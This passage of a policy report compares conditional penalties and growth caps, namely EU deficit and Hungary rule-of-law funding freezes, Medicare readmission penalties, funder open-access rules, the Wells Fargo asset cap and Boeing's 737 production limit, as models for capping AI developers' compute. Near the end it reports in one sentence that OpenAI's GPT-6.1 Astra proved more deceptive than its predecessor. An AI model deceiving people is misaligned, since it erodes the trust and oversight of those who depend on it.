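The Commission cited the difficult economy, the two countries' earlier reforms and their promises to do better. The timing was also politically awkward, because Spain had only a caretaker government after two inconclusive elections and Britain had just voted to leave the EU. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, said that people would not have understood even a symbolic fine. Germany's finance minister, usually a champion of strict budgets, reportedly lobbied for Spain. The 2011 reform had made it hard for ministers to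 block a fine, so the Commission made the decision to be lenient one step earlier in the process.

A fine for running too large a deficit would also have made the deficit larger. Even the maximum fine was small compared with the cost of complying, because Spain had overshot its target by 0.9% of GDP, more than four times as much. Cutting the deficit would have left the government with less debt, but that may not reassure ministers who have to raise taxes before an election.

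Spain's and Portugal's deficits later fell below 3% anyway. The limit may influence governments even without fines. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found that it drew deficits towards 3%. Governments ran fewer very large deficits, but also fewer large surpluses.

### Meeting the limit on paper

Governments achieved some of those figures more through accounting than through spending restraint. If a government gives its loss-making railway a subsidy worth 1% of GDP, the deficit rises by 1% of GDP. If it instead buys new shares in the railway for the same sum, it may be able to record the purchase as an investment, which leaves the deficit unchanged. Its debt rises either way, because it still has to borrow the money.

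Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff looked for this pattern in a 2006 study of 15 EU countries. A deficit normally raises government debt by the same amount, so they examined the difference between the deficit and the change in debt, called the stock-flow adjustment. After the EU introduced its deficit rules, governments seemed to use these adjustments to report smaller deficits, especially in recessions, when cutting spending hurts most. In terms of the decision rule, they turned to paper compliance when the cost of real compliance (*c*) was high.

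A gap can have innocent causes, such as an exchange-rate change that makes foreign debt more expensive, and some tricks leave no gap. In 1997, when France needed a deficit of about 3% of GDP to join the euro, France Télécom paid the state 37.5 billion francs to take over its workers' future pensions. The payment counted as income that year and cut the deficit by nearly half a percent of GDP, though most of the pension costs came later.

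After Greece admitted in 2009 that its deficit was several times what it had reported, the EU created a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP for governments that misreport statistics. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had hidden health spending, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 for misreporting Salzburg's debts. Spain challenged its fine in court and lost.

These cases were easier to enforce because investigators could compare the reported figures with the region's own records, and a weak economy could not excuse a discrepancy. The fines were also very small. Spain's was less than 1% of the maximum, so ministers could approve it without a political fight.

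In 2024 the EU reformed its deficit rules again, partly to make fines more credible by making them smaller. A country that takes no effective action now faces a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP, or about €1.5 billion for France, every six months until it acts. The Council opened procedures against seven countries that July, including France and Italy, and added Austria in 2025. It found in 2025 that Romania had not taken effective action, but Romania can't be fined because it doesn't use the euro. By the end of 2025, no country had paid a fine for its deficit under the old rules or the new ones.

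### Hungary's 27 super milestones

In 2022, EU institutions froze much larger sums for Hungary because they believed Viktor Orbán's government had weakened the courts and steered public contracts to its allies. European Law Blog's *Who Bears the Costs of Systemic Rule of Law Breaches?* puts the total at over €30 billion, frozen under three sets of rules. One covered €6.3 billion in regional funding. Another held up most other regional money until Hungary complied with the EU's charter of rights. The third required Hungary to meet 27 "super milestones" on corruption and the courts before receiving about €10 billion in pandemic recovery money.

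Hungary could bargain because many EU decisions need every country's agreement. The Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion under the first set of rules. The other governments reduced this to €6.3 billion in December 2022, as Hungary dropped its vetoes of a loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on companies.

Orbán's government created an Integrity Authority to look for misuse of EU money, and in 2023 it gave a council elected by judges more power over how the courts were run. On 13 December 2023, the Commission decided that the court reforms were sufficient and made €10.2 billion of regional money available.

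EU leaders met the next day. Euronews noted that Orbán had threatened to block €50 billion of aid to Ukraine. He left the room while the others agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he held up the aid until February. If the release was a bribe, it did not secure his support for the aid immediately.

The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release of funds to Hungary. The Commission argued that it had to pay because Hungary had formally completed the agreed steps, according to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*. In February 2024, the EU's own auditors condemned the linking of Hungary's money to its support for Ukraine, Schickler (2024) reported in *Court of auditors slams horse-trading with Orbán over rule of law*. They also warned that governments' remedies "do not necessarily go beyond simply checking boxes", according to Belga News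 Agency's *European Court of Auditors sees shortcomings in protection of EU financial interests*.

In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, recommended that the judges annul the release. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) lists her reasons, which were that the Commission had released the money before the necessary reforms were in force or being applied, and had not explained why. She thought Parliament had not adequately supported its claim that the Commission had misused its powers. Her opinion does not bind the court, which had still not ruled in October.

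Under her approach, the Commission has some freedom when it sets the conditions but almost none when it decides whether a country has met them. If the court agrees, the Commission will find it harder to trade a payment for a vote, and Hungary's new government could have to repay money that the Commission released to the old one.

The Commission enforced the super milestones more consistently. Apart from an advance of about €0.9 billion, it paid Orbán's government nothing from the recovery fund. Hungary also lost some regional money because EU rules cancel funds that a country can't claim in time, with no vote required. It lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and a similar sum a year later.

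The penalties also hurt universities. The EU excluded 21 Hungarian universities, which had about 60% of the country's students and staff, from new grants for research and student exchanges because political appointees controlled their boards. Six sued, but the EU's General Court held that the EU could withhold money from them without proving they had done anything wrong.

### After the 2026 election

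Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026 after promising to secure the release of the EU money. In May he and the Commission's president agreed on how Hungary could obtain €16.4 billion, with a deadline of 31 August for meeting the conditions on the recovery money. Zsiros (2026) reported in *Hungary says it has met all conditions* that parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer, most of them on the courts and corruption. Hungary also agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it.

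In October the EU lifted its anti-corruption freeze and released the remaining €4.2 billion. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets for its recovery payment. It judged the last one, a report evaluating some tax rules, only partly complete, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. Sources told Euronews that the resulting deduction would be "minimal" (*Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

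The August deadline probably explains the speed of the reforms, but Magyar had wanted many of them anyway. As with the World Bank's loans, the new government made more difference than extra years of pressure on the old one. But the frozen money may have helped Magyar win. The Independent's *EU legal adviser says billions in funding for Hungary were wrongly released* says the shortfall contributed to years of economic stagnation, and Magyar made it a campaign issue. Nobody has measured how many votes this gained him.

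It is also too early to know how well the reforms work, because courts and prosecutors had had only a few months to use the new laws when the Commission assessed them. The Commission may have been readier to trust Magyar than Orbán, as it had been with Donald Tusk's new government in Poland. In early 2024 it cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion after Tusk's government presented a plan to restore judicial independence, although Poland's president could still block the necessary laws.

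### Who has to act before the money stops

| | What officials check | Most the recipient can lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age | The text of a state law | 10% of highway construction money | Nobody; the law requires the cut |
| Deficit limit in 2016 | Budget figures and a government's efforts | 0.2% of GDP | The Commission and ministers |
| False statistics | Old accounts | 0.2% of GDP | The Commission and ministers |
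| Hungary's super milestones | Laws on courts and corruption, and how they work | About €10 billion | The Commission and ministers |

The size of the penalty doesn't explain these results by itself. South Dakota raised its drinking age to avoid losing less than half of one percent of its budget. Hungary's recovery money was worth nearly 5% of its annual GDP, and Orbán still refused to meet all of the EU's demands. Raising the drinking age reduced a state's tax revenue somewhat and angered a few voters. Independent courts and honest contracts could have deprived Orbán of much of his power, and no realistic sum would have made up for that.

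An automatic penalty, like an expiring chip licence, takes effect unless officials intervene, which makes the threat more credible. But this works best when the milestone is a matter of plain fact, such as what a law says. A cloud contract could automatically cut off a developer's access to chips if the developer failed to publish a safety framework, but not if its safety case was inadequate. Someone would have to judge the safety case, and the developer could lobby that person.

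The people who make an automatic rule can still end or change it. Congress ended the helmet penalty just as the Transportation Department was about to use it, and the EU rewrote its deficit rules after years of not enforcing them. The recipient may also control something the provider needs, as Hungary did with its veto. A developer whose models run in a government's defence systems could have comparable influence.

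## Penalties and growth limits on hospitals, researchers, a bank and an aircraft maker

Hospitals and companies are more like AI developers than state governments are, because managers can change how the organization works without passing a law. American regulators and research funders have penalized some of them and capped the growth of others. Researchers have studied the hospital penalties most closely.

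### Fewer patients coming back

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65, used to pay a hospital again whenever a patient it had discharged came back. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program to weaken the incentive this gave hospitals to readmit patients. According to *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions*, the programme took effect in October 2012. Medicare compares each hospital's rate of readmission within 30 days with the national average for similar hospitals, and cuts its payments if the rate is too high. The largest possible cut was 1% in the first year and rose to 3% by the third. The cut applies to payments for all Medicare inpatients, so a hospital that gets $100 million a year for them could lose $3 million.

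The programme began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, followed about 9 million hospital stays for these conditions:

| Condition | Readmitted within 30 days, 2006 | 2014 | Died within 30 days of discharge, 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 18.9% | 16.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
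| Heart failure | 23.0% | 21.4% | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Pneumonia | 17.4% | 16.5% | 7.6% | 8.6% |

After adjusting for how sick the patients were, Khera and colleagues found that readmission rates were flat until the spring of 2010 and then began to fall. For heart failure and pneumonia, they fell fastest after the announcement but before any hospital had lost money to penalties. Part of that fall came from record-keeping, so the hospitals' response to the threat was weaker than it looks.

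Medicare judges a hospital by comparing its readmissions with the number it would expect given how sick its patients are. Suppose a hospital discharges 500 heart-failure patients and 110 are readmitted. If Medicare expected 105 based on the patients' records, the hospital faces a penalty. If staff record more of each patient's other illnesses, the expected number might rise to 112, and the hospital would avoid the penalty without treating anyone differently.

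Hospitals did start recording more illnesses. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* describes a rule change in January 2011 that gave them more spaces on the claim form for secondary diagnoses. In 2018, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that coding changes explained 63% of the apparent fall in readmissions for the targeted conditions. In 2019, Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated that they explained 48%, and found that the remaining fall was no larger than the fall in their comparison groups.

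The figures from Khera and colleagues fit those estimates. Their adjusted trend implies that heart-failure readmissions fell by about 3 percentage points by 2014, but the unadjusted rate fell by only 1.6. The other half comes from the adjustment, so patients either were sicker or were only recorded as sicker. Hospitals were not necessarily gaming the programme, since the new form applied to everybody. If every hospital records more diagnoses, the average hospital gains no advantage over its competitors, but the programme looks more effective.

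Two other comparisons cast doubt on the penalty's effect. Hospitals that depend heavily on Medicare have the most to lose, so they should have improved most. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no such difference. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* found that readmissions for heart attacks and heart failure also fell among people aged 40 to 64, whom the programme did not target. Neither result is conclusive, because hospitals may well have changed their care for all patients, for example by having a nurse telephone everyone they discharged.

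Hospitals could also lower the rate by treating returning patients without formally admitting them. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2015, emergency department visits and short "observation" stays rose by more than readmissions fell, so more patients were returning to hospital overall. The economist Atul Gupta compared hospitals facing larger and smaller expected penalties and concluded in 2021 that the penalties reduced readmissions. He attributed only about half of the reduction to better care, and the rest to hospitals becoming more reluctant to readmit people.

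### Did the penalties kill heart patients?

If hospitals turned away patients who needed a bed, some might have died. In 2018 Wadhera and colleagues studied 8.3 million hospital stays. They found that the death rate among heart-failure patients in the month after discharge was already rising before 2010, by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. After the penalties were announced, it rose by 0.49 points, a difference of about 22 extra deaths for every 10,000 patients discharged. Most of these deaths were among people who had not been readmitted.

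Khera and colleagues used similar data and found no evidence that the programme had increased deaths. Deaths after discharge rose slightly faster after the announcement, but the change was not statistically significant. Over the 30 months before penalties began, it would amount to an increase of 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.45. The increase that Wadhera's team reported is well within that range, so the two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest.

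Khera and colleagues did find one significant change for the worse. In-hospital deaths among heart-attack and heart-failure patients had been falling, but the decline nearly stopped after the penalties were announced. It resumed once the penalties began, so they are unlikely to have caused the slowdown.

Wadhera's team also found no significant increase when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of within 30 days of discharge. This could mean that some patients who would once have died in hospital were dying soon after discharge. However, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* lists a study of about 124,000 heart-failure records in which de Lancer Julnes and Choi found that risk-adjusted deaths rose significantly in the penalty phase.

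A small increase in deaths among heart-failure patients is possible but unproven. Medicare has separate, weaker incentives to reduce deaths, but a provider that looked only at readmission rates would have called the programme a success and had no reason to check whether more patients were dying.

### Papers that anyone can read

Research funders had an easier condition to enforce. Many want the papers they pay for to be free to read, a policy called open access. By 2018, at least 50 funders and 700 research institutions had such a rule, according to *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018).

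In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, asked the researchers it funded to deposit their papers in PubMed Central, a free archive. They submitted fewer than 4% of eligible papers in the first eight months. A 2008 law made depositing compulsory, and compliance reached about 75% within a few years. In 2013 the NIH began delaying the next year's instalment of a grant if any paper from it was missing from the archive.

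The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had required open access to the papers it funded since the mid-2000s, but only 55% complied in 2012. It then began withholding the last 10% of a grant until the papers were free to read. In April 2014 the journal Nature reported that Wellcome had withheld payments 63 times and that its compliance rate had risen to 69%. The NIH's compliance rate had risen to 82%.

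Larivière and Sugimoto later checked more than 1.3 million papers covered by 12 funders' open-access rules. About two-thirds were free to read, according to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies* (2018). The share was around 90% for the NIH and Wellcome, but 23% for Canada's social science council, which did little to enforce its rule.

Some of that gap has nothing to do with money. Medical researchers already had a good archive, and many of their journals deposit papers for them. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory notes that compliance was rising across the funders as a whole. At the NIH, researchers had ignored a request to deposit their papers, but most complied once the law required it, before anyone enforced the rule. The financial penalty later raised compliance by perhaps 7 percentage points in its first year, much less than the legal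 requirement had.

Checking compliance takes almost no effort because PubMed Central gives each paper a number. Researchers list their papers with these numbers when they report on a grant, and software can flag any missing numbers. Nobody has to judge the research, and compliance is hard to fake because the only task is to put a readable copy online. About the only way to cheat is to leave the grant out of the paper's acknowledgements so that the software doesn't link the paper to the grant.

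In the decision rule, real compliance often takes less than an hour's work (*c*), the tranche may be worth several hundred thousand dollars (*V*), and detection is close to certain (*d*). Withholding is also easy, because the NIH only delays the money until the researcher uploads the paper, so officials can enforce the rule without ending anyone's career. A compute provider could use the same method for a milestone such as publishing a test report, but the provider would learn only that the report existed.

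### Wells Fargo stops growing

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts customers had not asked for. Other regulators had fined the bank $185 million in 2016, less than 1% of that year's profit. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the cap an "unprecedented punishment".

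A bank's assets are mostly its loans and investments. Wells Fargo could keep the ones it had and replace loans as customers repaid them, but it had to turn away some large deposits because deposits add to a bank's assets. The Fed averaged the bank's total assets over two quarters, so a busy week would not put it in breach.

To get the cap lifted, the bank had to make its board more effective and improve how it managed compliance and operational risk throughout the company, and an independent third party had to review the work (Wells Fargo, 2025). The Federal Reserve then reviewed both the bank's repairs and the third party's assessment, and made its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). A lenient third party would therefore not have been enough to lift the cap, a safeguard the Illinois audit law lacks.

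The order set 30 September 2018 as the date for the first outside review, and the bank's managers hoped to escape the cap soon afterwards. In December Reuters reported that the Fed had rejected the bank's plans and wanted stronger ones. A 2020 report by the Democratic staff of a House committee described several inadequate submissions to regulators. Tim Sloan, the chief executive, left in 2019 and Charlie Scharf replaced him. Scharf later said the bank had added about 10,000 people to its risk and control departments since 2018.

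The cap ended on 3 June 2025, after seven years and four months. Bloomberg estimated in 2020 that it had already cost Wells Fargo about $4 billion in profit. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, Wells Fargo did not grow, while JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew by 58%, partly by buying a failed competitor. To celebrate the cap's removal, Wells Fargo gave each of its 215,000 full-time employees $2,000, according to Particle.news' *Federal Reserve Removes $1.95 Trillion Asset Cap on Wells Fargo*. The payments cost about $430 million in total, more than twice the 2016 fine.

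The Fed relaxed the cap only once, in April 2020, when it stopped counting loans that Wells Fargo made to small businesses under two government pandemic programmes. It also required the bank to give up its profits from those loans. The Fed badly wanted the loans made, much as an aid donor wants its money to reach a poor country, but it made a narrow exception and kept the condition in place.

Michael Barr, who had been the Fed's vice chair for supervision, credited the bank's management, its board and strict supervision, and said all three needed to continue (RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025)). The cap probably kept managers focused on the problem, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the new chief executive and billions of dollars in later fines.

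The growth cap on Wells Fargo did not clearly work quickly, either. Citigroup received orders about its risk controls in 2020 without a growth cap, and regulators fined it $136 million in 2024 for making too little progress. By then Citigroup had been working on its problems for four years and Wells Fargo for six, and neither had finished. Some orders without a growth cap last much longer. For example, in February 2025 the Federal Reserve ended two orders from 2011 about Wells Fargo's mortgage business.

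Two days after the cap ended, House Financial Services Committee Democrats, who doubted that the bank was ready, sent the Fed a letter listing more recent trouble, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September 2024 another regulator had found weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering. The Fed's conditions concerned governance, so a bank can satisfy them and still treat customers badly, and these failings don't show that the Fed misjudged the conditions. The Fed kept the rest of the 2018 order in force when it removed the cap.

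A second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, copied the idea in October 2024, after the Canadian bank TD pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences. It limited TD's American retail banks to about $434 billion in assets. If TD misses its deadlines for fixing its problems, the regulator can make it cut those assets by up to 7%. Delay could therefore shrink TD's existing business, while Wells Fargo lost only growth.

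### Thirty-eight aircraft a month

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day until inspectors had checked them. On 24 January the FAA (2024) also refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX or open new production lines until the company had fixed its quality control. This held production at 38 aircraft a month.

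The regulator had tried a gentler method on Boeing before. In a settlement with the FAA (2015), Boeing paid $12 million and agreed to meet targets for things like the accuracy of inspection stamps and the timeliness of its paperwork. It risked another $24 million over five years if it fell short, and in 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of that because it had. By then, two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed and killed 346 people. The crashes were mainly due to design flaws that Boeing would have been unlikely to find by meeting the settlement's targets, but a few million dollars was also very little to the company.

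After the panel blew off, the FAA spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its main supplier of fuselages. It found faults in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and stored its parts, and gave the company 90 days to produce a plan. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), senior officials then met Boeing every week to go over its figures. The two sides settled on six indicators, which Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* (2026) defines:

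| Indicator | What Boeing counts |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of staff judged proficient in core skills |
| Rework on parts from suppliers and other Boeing plants | Hours spent correcting faulty work |
| Supplier shortages | Missing parts per day |
| Rework in final assembly | Hours per aircraft |
| Unfinished jobs | Tasks not done when an aircraft leaves final assembly |
| Ticketing performance | Faults found per finished aircraft before delivery |

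These are good things to watch, because mechanics who do jobs out of order are more likely to forget something, as they did with the bolts. But most of these measures also show how smoothly the factory runs. A company that wants to build more aircraft would already want fewer missing parts and less rework, so some of the improvement would probably have happened regardless.

For more than a year the limit made little difference. Airways reported that Boeing was building fewer than 38 aircraft a month in mid-2024, and a strike that autumn stopped production. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025). Until then, Boeing's own problems and the extra inspections slowed production, although the limit may have discouraged managers from trying to catch up too quickly.

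In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month after its inspectors reviewed the production lines, Yamat and Funk (2025) reported. Boeing then tested its production system at 47 a month, and in May 2026 it passed what it called a "capstone review" for that rate. It plans further increases of five at a time, about six months apart (AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*). News reports differ on whether the formal cap still exists, but Boeing still seeks the FAA's approval for each increase.

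### How far to trust the improvement

Boeing reports that defects in 737 fuselages are down 40% from 2025, and that the amount of unfinished work leaving final assembly has halved since March 2024. The trade journalist Scott Hamilton complained that Boeing had released very little data to support its claims of progress (Hamilton). The FAA sees the figures, but the public mostly cannot check them.

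The best evidence of change at Boeing is a remark by its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg. Boeing once hoped to build 57 aircraft a month at its main 737 factory, but he now says it can't "with our current safety and quality processes". The new processes take up too much of the factory's capacity to be only paperwork. But Ortberg was explaining why Boeing needs another production line, so he had a reason to stress the main factory's limits.

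There are also doubts about the FAA's oversight of Boeing. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing production problems were not effective (*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). AIN (2024) reported that the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit and did not require inspectors to review Boeing's checks on the first example of a new part. In a staff survey cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% of those who answered said schedule pressure did not lead to lower standards.

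The FAA has since taken more care in deciding whether Boeing employees may certify finished 737 MAX aircraft on its behalf, a power it withdrew in 2019. When officials tried to return some of that power in 2023, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*. In September 2025 the FAA began an eight-month test in which its inspectors and Boeing's worked alternate weeks. Lenient inspectors would have found fewer faults, but the FAA (2026) says the two groups' findings were comparable, so it returned the power to Boeing in full in July 2026.

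Most providers never make this kind of comparison, and it took the FAA little extra work because officials were already inspecting the aircraft. Its weakness is that Boeing's inspectors knew officials would compare their results. The FAA had already caught a Boeing employee pressing one of these inspectors to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. That was one of hundreds of quality violations from late 2023 and early 2024, for which Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026 (Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026)).

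The fine was the largest the law allowed, but it equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. Senator Richard Blumenthal said such fines were easily absorbed as a cost of business. In October 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to build four more 737 MAX aircraft a month. If an airline pays roughly $50 million for each, the extra aircraft bring in about $200 million a month, more than 60 times the fine.

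Boeing's recent delays have mostly come from inside the company. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported in September 2026 that a wing shortage was slowing the move to 47 aircraft a month. Boeing now expects to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. In November the FAA added a new 737 line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate, but Boeing could not deliver aircraft from the line until it passed a final audit (Johnsson and Ostrower 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

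Political pressure could make later reviews easier to pass. The Trump administration has featured Boeing orders in several trade agreements, and China agreed in May 2026 to buy 200 aircraft (The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*). These deals give the administration a reason to want Boeing to build aircraft faster. There is no public evidence that this has influenced the FAA.

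### Why a growth cap resembles a limit on compute

A company can pay a fine once and carry on, but under a growth cap it loses business every day it would otherwise have grown, and the losses add up until it fixes the problem. A regulator therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how large a penalty would be enough. A limit on a developer's chips would work the same way, because competitors could train larger models for as long as the limit lasted.

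Like an automatic penalty, the cap on Wells Fargo's growth stayed in place until the Fed acted to lift it, and it lasted through two changes of president. Politicians can still end an automatic rule, as Congress did with the highway-fund penalty for states without motorcycle helmet laws, but few voters demanded that Wells Fargo be allowed to grow.

Most important, a cap moves the burden of proof to the company. The FAA had to show that Boeing had broken particular rules on particular dates in order to fine it, but could keep the production limit just by saying it was not yet satisfied. That matters for AI because nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe or, in many cases, that it isn't. A regulator that must prove danger will rarely be able to act. One that can wait for evidence of safety loses nothing by waiting, but the company does, and a timid or hostile regulator could hold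 it back for years without justifying itself.

The same cap would be much harsher on an AI developer because AI developers grow much faster. In its seven years under a cap, Wells Fargo fell behind a competitor that grew by 58%. OpenAI's compute was growing roughly fourfold a year, which is 58% in about four months. At that rate, a rival could double its compute even in the six months between Boeing's planned increases. A regulator that took seven years to approve a developer's repairs would in effect have closed the company. Everyone involved would know this from the start, so the developer would fight the cap much harder than Wells Fargo did, and its investors and government customers would probably oppose it too. A cap on compute would need short reviews, several small increases and an evaluator who could start work immediately.

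A cap on total compute also lets a developer move chips from safety research to capabilities work, which caps on capabilities R&D try to prevent. Boeing couldn't take workers from its quality department for long, because the FAA would see more faults. A developer's models would also keep improving under a compute cap as its algorithms got better, whereas a cap of 38 aircraft a month directly limits a 737 factory's output.

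### Where the comparison fails

The Fed and the FAA had supervised these companies for decades before limiting their growth. Fed examiners work inside the largest banks, and FAA inspectors walk the factory floor and can read maintenance and production records. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers to Boeing's 40,000 or more, by View from the Wing's count, but it still has far more access than any government has to an AI developer. Outside evaluators now work at Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation.

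Both regulators also had settled standards to apply. An inspector can check whether an aircraft matches its approved design, including whether four bolts are in place. A bank's controls are harder to judge, which may be one reason the Fed took so long, but examiners could compare Wells Fargo with dozens of other banks. There is no settled standard for judging whether a developer has made a model's goals safe.

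Boeing's next step was also to build the same aircraft somewhat faster. It could try out 47 a month before asking for permission, and the faults it found at 42 were a reasonable guide to those it would find at 47. A developer that gets twice as many chips may train a model with abilities its last one lacked. Its good record with earlier models is therefore weaker evidence of how the new one will behave, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be more deceptive than the model before it.

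Neither Wells Fargo nor Boeing could easily avoid its regulator's limits. Wells Fargo can't take deposits in the United States without a bank charter, and an airline can't fly a Boeing aircraft that has no airworthiness certificate. In most of the world, though, an AI developer can train a model without a licence. If an American regulator capped the number of chips a developer owned, the developer could rent more abroad, unless the cap covered those too.

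Boeing's customers had limited choice. The company had more than 6,200 aircraft on order in April 2026, and an airline that ordered a 737 then would have waited until the 2030s. Most airlines stayed in the queue, so the production limit delayed more sales than it prevented. But a business that doesn't want to wait for a capped AI developer's next model can switch to a competitor's the same day. Unless the competitor faces the same cap, some of the work moves to a company that the regulator has not examined.
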